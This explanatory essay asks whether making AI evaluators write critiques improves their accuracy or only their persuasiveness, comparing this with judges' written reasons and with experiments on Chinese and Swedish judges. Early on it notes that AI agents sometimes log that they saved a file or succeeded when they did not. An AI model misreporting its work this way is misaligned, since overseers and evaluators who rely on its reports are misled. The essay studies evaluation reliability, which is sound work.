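# Does requiring written reasons make AI evaluators more accurate or only more persuasive?

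## AI evaluators that write reasons, and two views of what the reasons do

An AI evaluator is a language model that takes in a task and one or more AI systems' attempts at it, and returns a verdict, which may be a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two responses. Developers often also require a critique, meaning written reasons for the verdict, and they often ask for it before the verdict. Judges and government officials in many countries have to give written reasons for their decisions too. In both settings, the question is whether having to write reasons leads to more correct decisions or only makes decisions easier to accept.

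### Why models grade models

People remain the usual standard for whether an answer is any good, but their time is expensive. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, built a benchmark of 2,205 paired responses in seven languages. Their annotators spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair at about $25 an hour, which comes to $5 a pair. Longer material costs more. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, needed roughly 800 hours of human work to label 1,019 recordings of AI agents operating computers. (An agent here is a model that carries out a task step by step with software tools.)

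Automatic metrics such as BLEU, which scores a translation against a reference translation, are cheap by comparison. But You, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* that such metrics presuppose a task whose target someone can specify in advance. Nobody can do that for a condolence letter, but a language model can apply written grading instructions to this kind of open-ended work thousands of times an hour.

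Some of the resulting verdicts are used to rank models on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, which compares chatbots' answers to users' questions. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reproduces Arena-Hard's default prompt, which instructs the evaluator to answer the question itself, compare both chatbots' answers with its own, explain its assessment, and only then output one of five verdict labels.

Developers use other verdicts to train models. The model being trained produces two responses, the evaluator marks one as better, and an update makes the model more likely to produce responses like that one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models this way. At each training step, the model wrote two new stories for each of 192 prompts, and the evaluator compared each pair in both orders. A single run of about 460 steps therefore used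 well over 100,000 verdicts. Developers also use verdicts to decide which machine-written examples to train on.

Review of agents' work is the newest of these uses and has grown fast. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million code changes that AI agents had proposed on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, and found an AI review on 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The number of such cases rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third. Agents' work is also harder to grade than prose, because an agent may record in its log that it saved a file when it didn't, and an evaluator has to check the disk to find out. Some evaluators do open the file or run the code before they give a verdict (surveyed in You et al.). Evaluators that rely on the log alone tend to be too lenient. Sun et al.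 found that even the best ones too often passed failed runs in which the agent had declared success.

### One comparison, three evaluators

Some AI evaluators, called scalar reward models, output only a number for each response. Developers train generative reward models to write a critique and then a verdict, and use the verdicts to train another model. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes these as the two usual forms of reward model. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare responses.

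In an invented case, a user asks when a train will arrive if it leaves at 14:40 and the trip takes 95 minutes. Response A explains that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, gives 16:05 as the arrival time, and adds a friendly reminder to allow for delays. Response B gives only "16:15", which is correct.

| Evaluator | Output |
|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 1.9 for A, 1.2 for B |
| Verdict-only LLM judge | A |
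| Critique-first LLM judge | Response A converts the minutes correctly, but 14:40 plus 1 hour 35 minutes is 16:15, not 16:05. Response B is terse and right. Verdict: B |

The labels in the table name output formats. A verdict-only evaluator gives no reasons. A critique-first evaluator writes its reasons before the verdict, so the critique is part of the input from which the model computes the verdict and can change it. A verdict-first evaluator writes its reasons afterwards, too late to affect the verdict.

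The example favours the critique-first judge. The same judge could have written that Response A shows its working and addresses the traveller's connections, whereas Response B gives a time with no explanation, and then chosen A. Everything in that critique would be true and it would read well, but the verdict would be wrong.

Conversely, an evaluator can give poor reasons for a right verdict, since a choice between two options leaves plenty of room for luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. A human annotator preferred answer A because B contained historical errors. The generative reward model also chose A, but its critique called both answers factually correct and praised A for its structure. The paper puts the share of right verdicts with flawed critiques at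 20 to 30 percent, even among leading models. It counts a critique as flawed if another model found too little overlap with a human annotator's reasons, so some of those critiques may have been sound on other grounds.

### The accuracy view and the persuasion view

On what may be called the accuracy view, writing a critique before the verdict corrects more of an evaluator's verdicts than it makes wrong. One can test this by running the same evaluator on the same comparisons with and without a critique and counting the correct verdicts each time. Wang and colleagues start from this view. They say that generative reward models are more accurate and robust than scalar ones because the generative models reason explicitly before giving a verdict.

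The persuasion view holds that written reasons leave an evaluator's accuracy unchanged and make readers more likely to accept its verdicts, whether right or wrong. Persuasiveness here means the size of that increase in acceptance. To measure it, an experimenter shows the same verdicts to some readers with reasons and to others without, and counts acceptance separately for right and wrong verdicts. Separate counts are essential because, as *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) observes, a reader who accepts everything from a model that is right 90% of the time will score 90% without detecting a single error.

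Experiments on explanations of AI outputs in general have had mixed results. Participants in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) relied more on an AI system's predictions when these came with explanations, but their decisions were no more accurate on average, which fits the persuasion view. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment on questions from the LSAT (the American law school admission test) in which model-written explanations raised agreement with correct predictions from 62.5% to 89.2% and recovery from incorrect ones from 27.5% to 47.5%. Participants with explanations caught more errors but still missed over half of them.

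The reader may itself be a model. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 model judges rejected wrong answers about 13 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation.

The two views conflict on accuracy, but their main claims are compatible. A critique can improve the verdicts and also make the remaining errors more persuasive. Suppose an evaluator gives 100 verdicts, of which 70 are right without critiques and 75 with them. Suppose also that readers accept 60% of verdicts without critiques and 80% of verdicts with them, whether right or wrong. Readers then accept 18 wrong verdicts without critiques and 20 with them, even though the evaluator makes fewer errors. They also accept 60 right verdicts instead of 42, so whether critiques are worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrongly accepted verdict does.

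Neither view allows for the possibility that requiring written reasons makes verdicts worse. Mikhailov and colleagues tested twelve LLM judges with and without critiques before the verdict. They scored agreement with human preferences by macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives each possible label (A, B or a tie) equal weight, however rare. When the judges assessed relevance, truthfulness and the other criteria in separate calls, critiques lowered the average score by 1.5 points. When the judges assessed all the criteria in one call, critiques raised the average by 1.4 points. But much of that gain came from three weak models that also began to produce usable verdicts more often, and six of the other nine models got worse.

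*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared all three output formats and found that verdict-first judges were the most accurate in five of eight settings. This result is hard to reconcile with the simple accuracy view, because a critique written after the verdict cannot have corrected it.

### What counts as a right verdict

Accuracy is the share of an evaluator's verdicts that match the reference label, the answer researchers take as correct. The meaning of an accuracy score therefore depends a good deal on where the labels came from.

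Human labels record what somebody preferred. In PRIMEAPE, a single annotator labelled each pair before a review stage, so Mikhailov and colleagues could not measure agreement between annotators. When *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) asked three people to rate how comprehensive some model-written legal reasoning was, their agreement was only 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three LLM judges agreed more with each other on the same question, at 0.41, but each correlated only weakly with the average human rating.

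A programmatic check or an answer key records whether an output meets a fixed test. *JudgeBench* (2024) based its labels on objective correctness in areas such as mathematics and coding, because crowds are a poor guide to which of two difficult answers is right. Many strong models that year did barely better than chance on it. Checks can also be wrong. Sun and colleagues found that the best model judges disagreed with existing benchmarks' hand-written checks on about a quarter of desktop tasks, though the judge or the check could be wrong, or the task ambiguous. Checks and people may also disagree by design. OSReward's annotators had to fail any agent that gave a correct answer without obtaining or verifying it on the computer, whereas a check that only compared the answer with a key would pass that agent.

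An AI evaluator's score can differ greatly between one set of labels and another. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, took majority votes from panels of 17 LLM judges. The majority disagreed with human preferences on 34% of items from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, and with the answer key on 23% of items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Because the tasks differ as well as the labels, this comparison cannot separate their effects.

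Labels from a stronger model are the cheapest to collect but the hardest to interpret. Raychev and colleagues trained a large model on pairs of stories ranked by Reddit users' votes, and it matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used its verdicts as reference labels for smaller evaluators. One critique-first evaluator reached 83% accuracy, meaning it agreed with the large model 83% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often it would have agreed with the voters, let alone with a careful critic.

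Agreement between models can also overstate their agreement with people. Mikhailov and colleagues found that Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged 0.46 among their five best judges but only 0.28 between those judges and human annotators. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five judges gave the same verdict but the human label was different.

In the train example, an answer key favours Response B, but hurried readers might well favour A. A critique that catches the arithmetic error would then raise the evaluator's accuracy when measured against the key and lower it when measured against the readers' choices.

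### The comparison with courts and agencies

Courts and government agencies had rules requiring written reasons long before language models existed. Lawyers have argued for generations over what written reasons accomplish, and researchers have tested some of their arguments in experiments on people. That history provides hypotheses to test on AI evaluators and a reason not to assume that a thorough opinion is correct. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* reports a small parallel in language models that predicted the outcomes of European Court of Human Rights cases. Across 60 rated outputs, there was almost no correlation (0.08) between the comprehensiveness of the reasoning and the correctness of the prediction.

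The comparison with judges is weak in at least two ways. A judge who writes a poor opinion may face reversal on appeal, the scorn of colleagues or a stalled career, and anticipating critical readers may account for some of the benefit that people credit to the writing itself. A language model has no career or reputation at stake in any particular verdict, although its developers may have rewarded certain kinds of critique during training.

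Human judges and language models also write differently. A human judge can draft an opinion, find that the argument fails, discard the draft and decide the other way. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and what it has written stays in the text from which it computes the next token. It can still reverse itself within that text. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that AI judges opened with the letter of one response and then reasoned their way to the other on between 0 and 5.5% of pairs. Some models also generate a long draft before their visible output, which makes them a little more like a human judge who can discard a draft.

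## What lawyers say written reasons do

American judges say an opinion "won't write" when they can't justify the result as they draft it. A judge might vote to reverse a lower court, find no respectable argument for reversal from the law and the facts, and change the result. Legal writers tell such stories to defend a reason requirement, which is a rule that a decision must come with written reasons. They usually call this benefit discipline. Lawyers also argue that stated reasons commit the judge in later cases, let other people find errors, and make the losing side and the public more willing to accept the outcome. A reason requirement could have any of these effects without the others.

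### Discipline

Patricia Wald, then a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* (1995) that the true test of a result comes after the judges have agreed on it, when one of them has to reason it out on paper. She says it is not so unusual for that judge to change the rationale midway, or even the result. Richard Posner, another appeals judge, offered an explanation the same year, which Oldfather (2008) quotes in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*. He argued that reasoning that seemed sound in the head can look half-baked on paper, because writers who reread their own words start to wonder how an audience would react. Alvin Rubin, also a judge, was more exact about what goes wrong, saying that the judge cannot reach the desired result in "acceptable professional form".

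Rubin's wording also shows the limit of the claim, because a judge will find a result impossible to justify in writing only if the profession's standards rule out every argument for it. Where two respectable lines of precedent point in opposite directions, a competent judge can write the opinion either way. Wald herself noticed that one court could have a "winning" and a "losing" formulation of what was supposedly a single legal standard. So drafting catches decisions that have no presentable argument, but many wrong decisions have one. The judges' stories also don't show how often drafting catches a wrong decision, because judges remember the drafts that collapsed but have no reason to remember the wrong decisions that were easy to write up.

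*Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) suggests that giving written reasons may discipline decision-makers in two ways, through the work of writing and through accountability for what they put on record. Wald strongly emphasizes accountability. A judge may work on a published opinion for weeks or months, knowing that later courts will follow it and that readers will hold her responsible for its logic. But in the year to September 1994, federal appeals courts used unpublished opinions for 74.2% of the cases they decided on the merits. These were typically a few sentences long, were mostly drafted by law clerks, and could not be cited as precedent. Wald thought that explaining a settled result this way, within hours, invited "no backward looks or self-doubt". When a bar committee applied her court's criteria for choosing which cases to treat so briefly, it questioned the court's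 choice in 40% of the cases it studied.

An AI evaluator writes its critique quickly, for one case, and perhaps nobody reads it. The critique is more like one of these short rulings than a published opinion, so even if writing reasons helped judges a lot, that would be weak evidence that critiques help models.

Oldfather, a law professor, concluded from psychological research that putting reasons into words improves some decisions and worsens others. People who talked while solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires moving discs between pegs in a strict sequence, did better than people who worked in silence. People who wrote out their thinking were also less swayed by how an experimenter framed a choice. But explaining made people worse at recognising faces. People who reflected on why they liked or disliked various strawberry jams gave ratings further from those of experts. And when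 people had to justify in writing which stories were analogous, they focused on surface similarities and missed deeper ones.

Psychologists call the harmful effect verbal overshadowing. People who have to explain a judgment give too much weight to whatever is easiest to put into words. Oldfather thinks this could happen to a judge who must weigh many things at once, for example in deciding whether evidence would prejudice a jury more than inform it. Writing out reasons might make that decision worse and leave the judge more confident in it. He expects writing to help where the law requires step-by-step reasoning, and to change nothing in easy cases, where settled law dictates the answer. He is cautious about these claims because few of the experiments involved writing, none involved judging, and writers, unlike speakers, can reread and revise their words.

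The distinction applies fairly naturally to AI evaluators. Checking a train's arrival time takes logical steps, but choosing the better of two condolence letters is closer to rating jam. An evaluator that has to write a critique might favour the letter whose merits are easier to list.

### Commitment, review and acceptance

Frederick Schauer, a legal philosopher, argues in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that giving a reason commits a judge in later cases, because a reason is more general than the decision it supports. Suppose a judge refuses to admit a diary as evidence and explains that the other side cannot cross-examine its author. Her reason applies to every document whose author is unavailable, whereas an unexplained ruling would have settled only the diary. If a party she likes better later offers a letter from a dead man, she has to exclude that too or explain what makes it different. The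 commitment is provisional, but she needs a strong enough reason to override it.

Committing to a reason can also improve the current decision. A judge who thinks about the other cases her reason would cover may discover that she doesn't believe it. But she sees only one set of facts and may write a reason that works badly in other cases. *Within the Sound of Silence* (2025) argues that in some hard cases a court should settle the dispute without developing doctrine, and gives *Bush v. Gore*, the case that ended the 2000 presidential election, as an example. In *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), Schauer accepts part of this drawback and defends the formal side of legal thinking, including its resistance to doing what seems best in each particular case. A judge who keeps to her reasons may therefore become more consistent but get some cases wrong that she would otherwise have got right.

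Lawyers also argue that written reasons help reviewers, even if writing them teaches the judge nothing. Wald points out that higher courts exist partly to correct lower ones, and that litigants, lawyers and the press also need to know why a judge ruled as she did. If a judge writes that the parties signed a contract on 3 May, the loser can check that date against the contract. Reviewers cannot check a reason the judge left out. Oldfather describes how unwritten reasons also cause trouble in lower courts. A judge may follow a higher court's stated doctrine exactly and still be reversed, because the higher court had acted on a preference it did not write down.

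Judges also give reasons to win people over. Wald says that federal judges tell elected officials what to do although no voter chose them, and that explaining themselves is one of the few ways they have of justifying that power. A curt, dismissive ruling, she says, leaves the losing party feeling that the case never had a chance and that the court took as little trouble as possible to say why. Posner (2013), in *Judicial Opinions and Appellate Advocacy in Federal Courts*, writes that judges "tend not to be candid about how they decide cases", partly because they want to deflect the hostility of the people who lose. If so, winning acceptance conflicts with allowing review, because reasons that a judge chose to placate the loser are of little help to anyone trying to find out where the decision went wrong.

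### The realist objection and the case for silence

In the 1920s and 1930s a loose group of American lawyers, the legal realists, argued that written opinions misrepresent how judges decide. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in 1929 that a judge typically forms a hunch from the facts and only then looks for a rule to support it. On this view, an opinion is often a rationalization, giving reasons that justify the decision but did not produce it.

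Spellman and Schauer (2012), in *Legal Reasoning*, connect the hunch to two well-studied habits of mind. Motivated reasoning is thinking steered by the conclusion one wants, and confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that one was right. They use the classroom example of a rule against vehicles in a park, which settles the matter for a car but not for a skateboard. A judge who already has a view about skateboards will probably look into the rule's purpose and find that it supports her view. She will then write in her opinion that the purpose led her to the result. Spellman and Schauer add that the early realists rarely did systematic research, and they treat the effect of legal training on these habits as an empirical question. Experimenters have since tested parts of that question. Liu (2016), in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, did so with sitting Chinese judges.

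One reply to the realists is that hunches don't matter. The philosophers Richard Wasserstrom and Martin Golding, both of whom Oldfather discusses, distinguish how a judge finds a result from how she justifies it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed by a fire. Chemists can test the structure in other ways, so its origin doesn't count against it. Similarly, an opinion can show that a result is legally sound however the judge reached it.

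Oldfather thinks this works only if the justification really tests the decision, and almost any result will pass when the law supports either outcome. He also doubts that judges reach a decision and justify it in separate steps. A judge may start with "the defendant wins", narrow that to "the defendant wins because the plaintiff was careless too", and occasionally end up ruling for the plaintiff. A legal realist and someone who believes writing disciplines judges could then both be describing the same judge. They disagree about how often writing overturns the hunch, and whether it does so more often when the hunch was wrong.

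Cohen (2015), in *When Judges Have Reasons Not to Give Reasons*, accepts that reason-giving is important but argues that it often conflicts with guidance, sincerity and efficiency, so judges must balance it against them. Wald's description of appeals panels shows how sincerity suffers. A judge writing an opinion needs at least one colleague's agreement, so she adopts the rationale that a colleague will sign, even if it isn't the one that persuaded her. If the judges each gave their own reasons, they would be more sincere, but lawyers would have no single rule to guide them. Efficiency can suffer too, because a trial would take far too long if the judge wrote an opinion on every objection.

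Cohen, who did a field study of a French administrative court, is even more sceptical. She concludes that giving reasons can rarely guarantee any particular value, and that what people gain from the reasons depends on how the court's members see their own work.

### How American courts police agencies' reasons

American courts hold government agencies to stricter rules about giving reasons than they hold other courts to. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency that makes a rule by the usual procedure to publish a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The Act also requires courts to set aside agency action that is arbitrary or capricious (Chen and Libgober, 2021, *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*). Three Supreme Court cases show what courts look for.

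The oldest case is *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the Commission was considering a plan to reorganise the company. The Commission refused to let them exchange that stock on the same terms as other holders because, it said, principles already laid down by courts prohibited such purchases. The Supreme Court found that those principles did not. The Commission's lawyers also defended the order as a sensible use of the Commission's experience in protecting investors. The Court said it did not matter whether the Commission might have made findings to support this defence, because it had made none. Justice Frankfurter wrote for the Court that the agency's reasons did not need "artistic refinement" but had to be the ones on which it had acted.

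The Court sent the case back, and four years later it returned. The Commission had, in Justice Murphy's words for the majority, "recast its rationale, and reached the same result". This time the Court upheld the order, so the managers fared no better than they had under the first one. Justice Jackson complained in dissent that it was the identical order the Court had so recently held invalid. One can read the episode as a success, since the public got the agency's real policy judgment in place of a bad legal argument, or equally as an agency learning what to write.

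Lower courts are treated differently from agencies. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) notes that an appeals court may affirm a lower court's judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons for it. The Supreme Court explained the difference in *Chenery*. An appeals court can state the correct legal ground itself, so sending a case back just for the lower court to reach the same result for the right reason would be wasteful. But Congress had entrusted the policy judgment to the Commission, and a court that supplied the missing policy reason would be making the agency's decision for it.

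Researchers who report an AI evaluator's accuracy count a right verdict as right whatever the critique says, just as an appeals court upholds a lower court's right judgment even if the lower court's reasoning was wrong. Under the *Chenery* approach, if an evaluator picked the better essay on the French Revolution for a bad reason, the verdict would go back to the evaluator for reconsideration.

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Court looked at whether an agency's reasons supported its decision. The federal road safety agency had required new cars to have either airbags or seatbelts that fastened automatically. In 1981 it dropped the requirement. It was no longer confident that the rule would save many lives, because carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of cars and most owners would be able to detach them. The Court found that the agency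 had not explained why, if detachable belts were the problem, it didn't require airbags instead.

Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between its factual findings and its choice. Its decision fails if it relied on factors that Congress did not want considered, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. The decision also fails if the explanation is too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of opinion. A careful reader can apply much of this test by comparing the explanation with the evidence.

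A coherent explanation was not enough in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce had announced that the 2020 census would ask whether people were citizens. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department had requested the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in voting. According to Justia's summary of the case, however, the record showed that the Secretary had begun working to add the question a week after taking office, with no concern for the Act, and that his staff had tried to get other agencies to request the data before turning to the voting rights rationale.

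Five justices agreed that the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census was contrived. They sent the decision back even though, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back*, it was reasonable and supported by the evidence. The government then ran short of time and printed the forms without the question. The Court said that an agency may have unstated reasons alongside its stated ones, and that courts should rarely examine a record as extensive as this one. Without that record, though, the justices could hardly have told the contrived reason from a genuine one.

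### Predictions for AI evaluators

If writing disciplines a model as it is supposed to discipline a judge, a critique-first evaluator should be right more often than the same model in verdict-only or verdict-first format. If Oldfather is right, the gain should be largest on tasks with checkable steps and may turn into a loss where quality is hard to put into words. When a critique reverses the verdict the model would otherwise have given, that verdict should usually have been wrong.

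Legal realists would predict that the critique will seldom change the verdict. An irrelevant note that an earlier reviewer liked Response A, for example, might shift the verdict even though the critique covers only clarity and correctness. The census case suggests that reading the critique will not be enough to detect this. An experimenter would have to compare the verdicts with and without the note.

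If the argument from review is right, people who see the critique will catch more of the evaluator's wrong verdicts than people who see only the verdict, without rejecting more of the right ones. A critique can help even if it is a rationalization, because a reader can check that 14:40 plus 95 minutes is not 16:05 however the evaluator reached its verdict. If the acceptance claim is right, readers who see the critique will accept more verdicts, both correct and incorrect, as the persuasion view predicts.

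Commitment requires the evaluator to remember its earlier reasons, unlike review and acceptance, which are up to the reader. Many AI evaluators handle each comparison in a separate call, starting from the same trained model and whatever text the developer supplies. If such an evaluator prefers Response A today "because it shows its working", that reason is not in its input tomorrow, and it can penalise another response for showing its working without having to explain the inconsistency. Asking for critiques therefore cannot make the model keep to its earlier reasons. Any consistency between its verdicts comes from its training or its instructions.

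Developers can imitate precedent by putting earlier critiques into the prompt, but then the model is following a text that somebody chose for it, much as a new judge follows decisions she did not write. Within a single call, a critique-first evaluator is committed, more weakly, to the critique it has just written. Wald's judge is also disciplined by looking ahead, because she worries about how an opinion will affect later cases and about having to answer for it. A model without memory has no counterpart to this either, since it will not carry this case into the next one.

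## Experiments on judges and officials who must write reasons

Lawyers credited written reasons with disciplining judges long before anyone tested the claim on real judges. In May 2016, Liu tested it on judges from across Zhejiang province, in eastern China, who were taking an academic writing course at a college in Hangzhou. They took part during class, on their own laptops and tablets. Nearly all sat in local courts, and their average age was 32.

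### Reasons before or after the decision

The judges read about a poor man who hit another man with his motorcycle while rushing his pregnant wife to hospital after her waters had broken. The victim spent 56 days in hospital and lost more income than the rider could easily repay. Chinese law required the rider to pay the full amount, and the judges had to say whether they would reduce it. Every judge wrote reasons, but one group gave a decision first and explained it on the next web page, while the other could not open the decision page until they had written their reasons.

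Of the 44 judges who decided first, 14 (32%) awarded full compensation, compared with 24 of the 37 (65%) who wrote first. The average award was about 138,000 yuan among those who decided first and 183,000 among those who wrote first. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide between the two percentages only about three times in a thousand.

Of the experiments on judges, Liu's comes closest to comparing a critique-first evaluator with a verdict-first one, and the effect is large. The judges who wrote first also followed the law more often. But Liu picked a case in which the law conflicted with sympathy, so the result shows that writing first led judges to favour the law over sympathy. It doesn't show that writing first corrects mistakes about what the law is.

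Liu's companion experiment on legal language used a case in which kidnappers had seized a businessman and his nephew, and the businessman had killed an innocent person to save them both. Chinese law did not settle whether he was guilty of murder, and Liu predicted that judges who thought harder would be more lenient because they would give weight to the two lives saved. Adding the technical name of a defence to the arguments raised acquittals from 31% to 56%. The theory therefore predicts a move away from gut reaction, which was a move towards the law in the motorcycle case only because of that case's facts.

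Judges who wrote first in the motorcycle case were also less confident in their decisions, averaging 56% against 69% for the others. Liu infers that the others talked themselves into their decisions while explaining them. Writing first could just as well have raised doubts. A later experiment on a different case suggests that it does, since judges who wrote nothing were 72% confident and those who wrote first were 64% confident. Oldfather had worried that writing out reasons might leave a judge with a worse decision and more confidence in it, but the judges who wrote first in these experiments were less confident.

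### An irrelevant bribe

The later experiment, held at the same college in September 2016 with 145 judges, examined bias. In the case, armed robbers smash the windows of a Ms Long's car, grab a handbag containing 80,360 yuan and flee on a motorcycle. She drives after them and knocks them down, and one dies. The judges had to choose between legitimate self-defence, which carries no punishment, and excessive self-defence, which is manslaughter. Liu told about half of them that Ms Long was a government official, that the money was a bribe she had solicited that day, and that another court would deal with the bribery separately. The bribe had no legal bearing on whether her self-defence was excessive.

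Roughly a third of the judges decided straight away. Another third first wrote reasons that might justify each of the two verdicts. The rest had to wait a minute before going on.

| Procedure | Average sentence, bribe not mentioned | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Convictions, bribe not mentioned | Convictions, bribe mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 56% | 71% |
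| Write reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 60% | 57% |
| Wait one minute | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 48% | 62% |

The bribe nearly tripled the average sentence among judges who decided at once, but added about four months among those who wrote first. Yet when the experiment ended, 73% of the judges said that feelings about the parties influenced their decisions never or only in extreme circumstances. The timing of the writing may also have mattered. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) describes an earlier experiment in which judges wrote their reasons after the verdict. A defendant's irrelevant characteristics still swayed the verdicts, though the judges never mentioned those characteristics in their reasons.

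The evidence that writing reduced the effect of the bribe is weaker than it looks in the table. The two increases, 1.30 years and 0.34 years, differ by 0.96 years with a standard error of 0.53, so the data are compatible with a reduction of two years and also with none. Each group had only 20 to 27 judges. The later journal article, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), describes judges who wrote first as significantly less affected. The comparison in the 2016 dissertation reached only the 10% level of significance, which doesn't support wording that strong.

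The conviction rates also show that a fall in bias can reveal little about accuracy. Liu based the facts on several real cases that Chinese judges had decided differently, so the right verdict is uncertain. If it was manslaughter, knowing about the bribe raised the share of right verdicts from 56% to 71% among judges who decided at once, while judges who knew about the bribe but wrote first were right only 57% of the time. If it was self-defence, writing first raised the share of right verdicts from 29% to 43% among judges who knew about the bribe, but lowered it from 44% to 40% among those who didn't.

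None of these differences in convictions is statistically reliable. The judges who wrote first were still badly split, and if only one verdict was right, at least four in ten of them got it wrong. The dissertation suggests that the less confident judges were more likely to decide correctly, but the experiment measured whether an irrelevant fact influenced their verdicts, not whether those verdicts were correct.

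Liu used a second case to check whether writing reasons made judges ignore everything that reflected badly on a defendant. In this case, a waiter whose wages were three months late stole 23,172 yuan. Half the judges learned that he had recently left prison after an earlier theft, which under Chinese law calls for a longer sentence. That fact added about a year to the sentence whether the judges decided at once (1.05 years), wrote reasons first (1.01) or waited (0.85).

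The comparison between the two cases is flawed, though, because the judges wrote different kinds of reasons. They listed reasons for both verdicts in the bribery case, but in the theft case they explained only why the sentence they were about to give was appropriate. The earlier theft may have kept its full effect because it was legally relevant, or because one-sided reasons change very little. A judge who only had to defend her own verdict on Ms Long might have stayed as biased as the judges who wrote nothing. AI evaluators' critiques can cover both sides or only one, depending on the prompt.

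### Writing, waiting and delegating

The one-minute pause reduced the bribe's effect on sentences about as much as writing did. The bribe added 0.33 years to the average sentence after a pause and 0.34 years after writing, so putting reasons into words may not be what helps. However, the pause groups were also small, and the pause barely changed the bribe's effect on convictions, which rose by 14 points after a pause and 15 points when judges decided immediately. The pause also involved more than waiting, because the screen suggested that judges reread the case and consider the proper decision. Liu treats the result as only preliminary evidence that writing works by making judges deliberate.

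Judges who decided at once took 206 seconds on average, those who had to wait took 284, and those who wrote reasons took 322. The writers had about two minutes more than the judges who decided at once, which is enough for a few sentences, so any benefit in this experiment came from writing something much closer to a short critique than to a published opinion.

Other research on time does not fully fit the theory. *Judicial Decision-Making* (Engel, 2022), a survey of experiments on judging, describes one in which time pressure made law students less confident and more likely to follow the law straightforwardly. In Hangzhou, the judges who wrote before deciding the motorcycle case followed the law more often, and the judges who took longer over the bribery case were less confident. The survey also describes a natural experiment in Israel, where a nearly random cut in workload gave judges more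 time for each case. They worked more diligently, and civil plaintiffs won more often. More time evidently changes decisions, but plaintiffs winning more often doesn't show that more decisions were right.

Judges' decisions may shift even when they write nothing about the case. Liu asked some judges to explain a difficult principle of German property law that had nothing to do with wills, supposedly to test their knowledge. They then decided whether a man could leave his estate to his mistress instead of the wife who had nursed him. Of these judges, 68% upheld the bequest, compared with 46% of those who did not do the exercise, a difference that is only marginally significant. If it is real, some of the apparent benefit of writing reasons may come from putting judges in a legal frame of mind, which almost any legal exercise might do.

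Letting someone else write the reasons for a decision seems to reinforce the decision-maker's bias. Liu found this in the 2018 article, in an experiment modelled on judges who leave their opinions to law clerks. The effect may arise because a judge who expects someone else to find the reasons has less cause to look for weaknesses in her first reaction. The finding matters for the clerk-drafted rulings that Wald described. It may also matter for AI evaluation, where a developer can take the verdict from one model and have another write the explanation.

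### Other biases and other decision-makers

*Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues, 2018) tested two-sided reasons on a much larger sample. Questionnaires went to all 667 professional judges at Sweden's municipal courts and to 738 lay judges, who are members of the public without legal training. Of these, 239 professionals and 372 lay judges replied. The judges read about an assault trial in which one witness had served two years in prison for illegal possession of weapons and arms trafficking. They then rated whether this counted against his credibility not at all, somewhat, clearly or strongly. One group first had to write down why it might matter and why it might not.

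Most professionals gave the conviction no weight, whether they wrote reasons (79%) or not (76%). Seven of the 143 who wrote nothing thought it counted clearly or strongly against him, compared with none of the 96 who wrote reasons. Using a statistical model of the answers, Zenker and colleagues estimated an 87% probability that writing reduced the weight professionals gave the conviction, which they called weak evidence. For lay judges the probability was 38%, so writing was more likely to have increased the weight than reduced it. The result for lay judges is more discouraging because they gave the conviction more weight to begin with and so had more room to improve.

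Even the small effect on professionals may have come from differences in who replied. Fewer judges returned the questionnaire when it asked for reasons, and Zenker and colleagues excluded those who returned it without writing any. The 96 judges who gave reasons may have had more time than the 143 who weren't asked for them. The study also had no correct answer to compare the judges' answers with. It counted giving the conviction less weight as a reduction in bias, but one could reasonably think that an arms trafficker is a somewhat less credible witness, in which case the judges who gave his record no weight were wrong.

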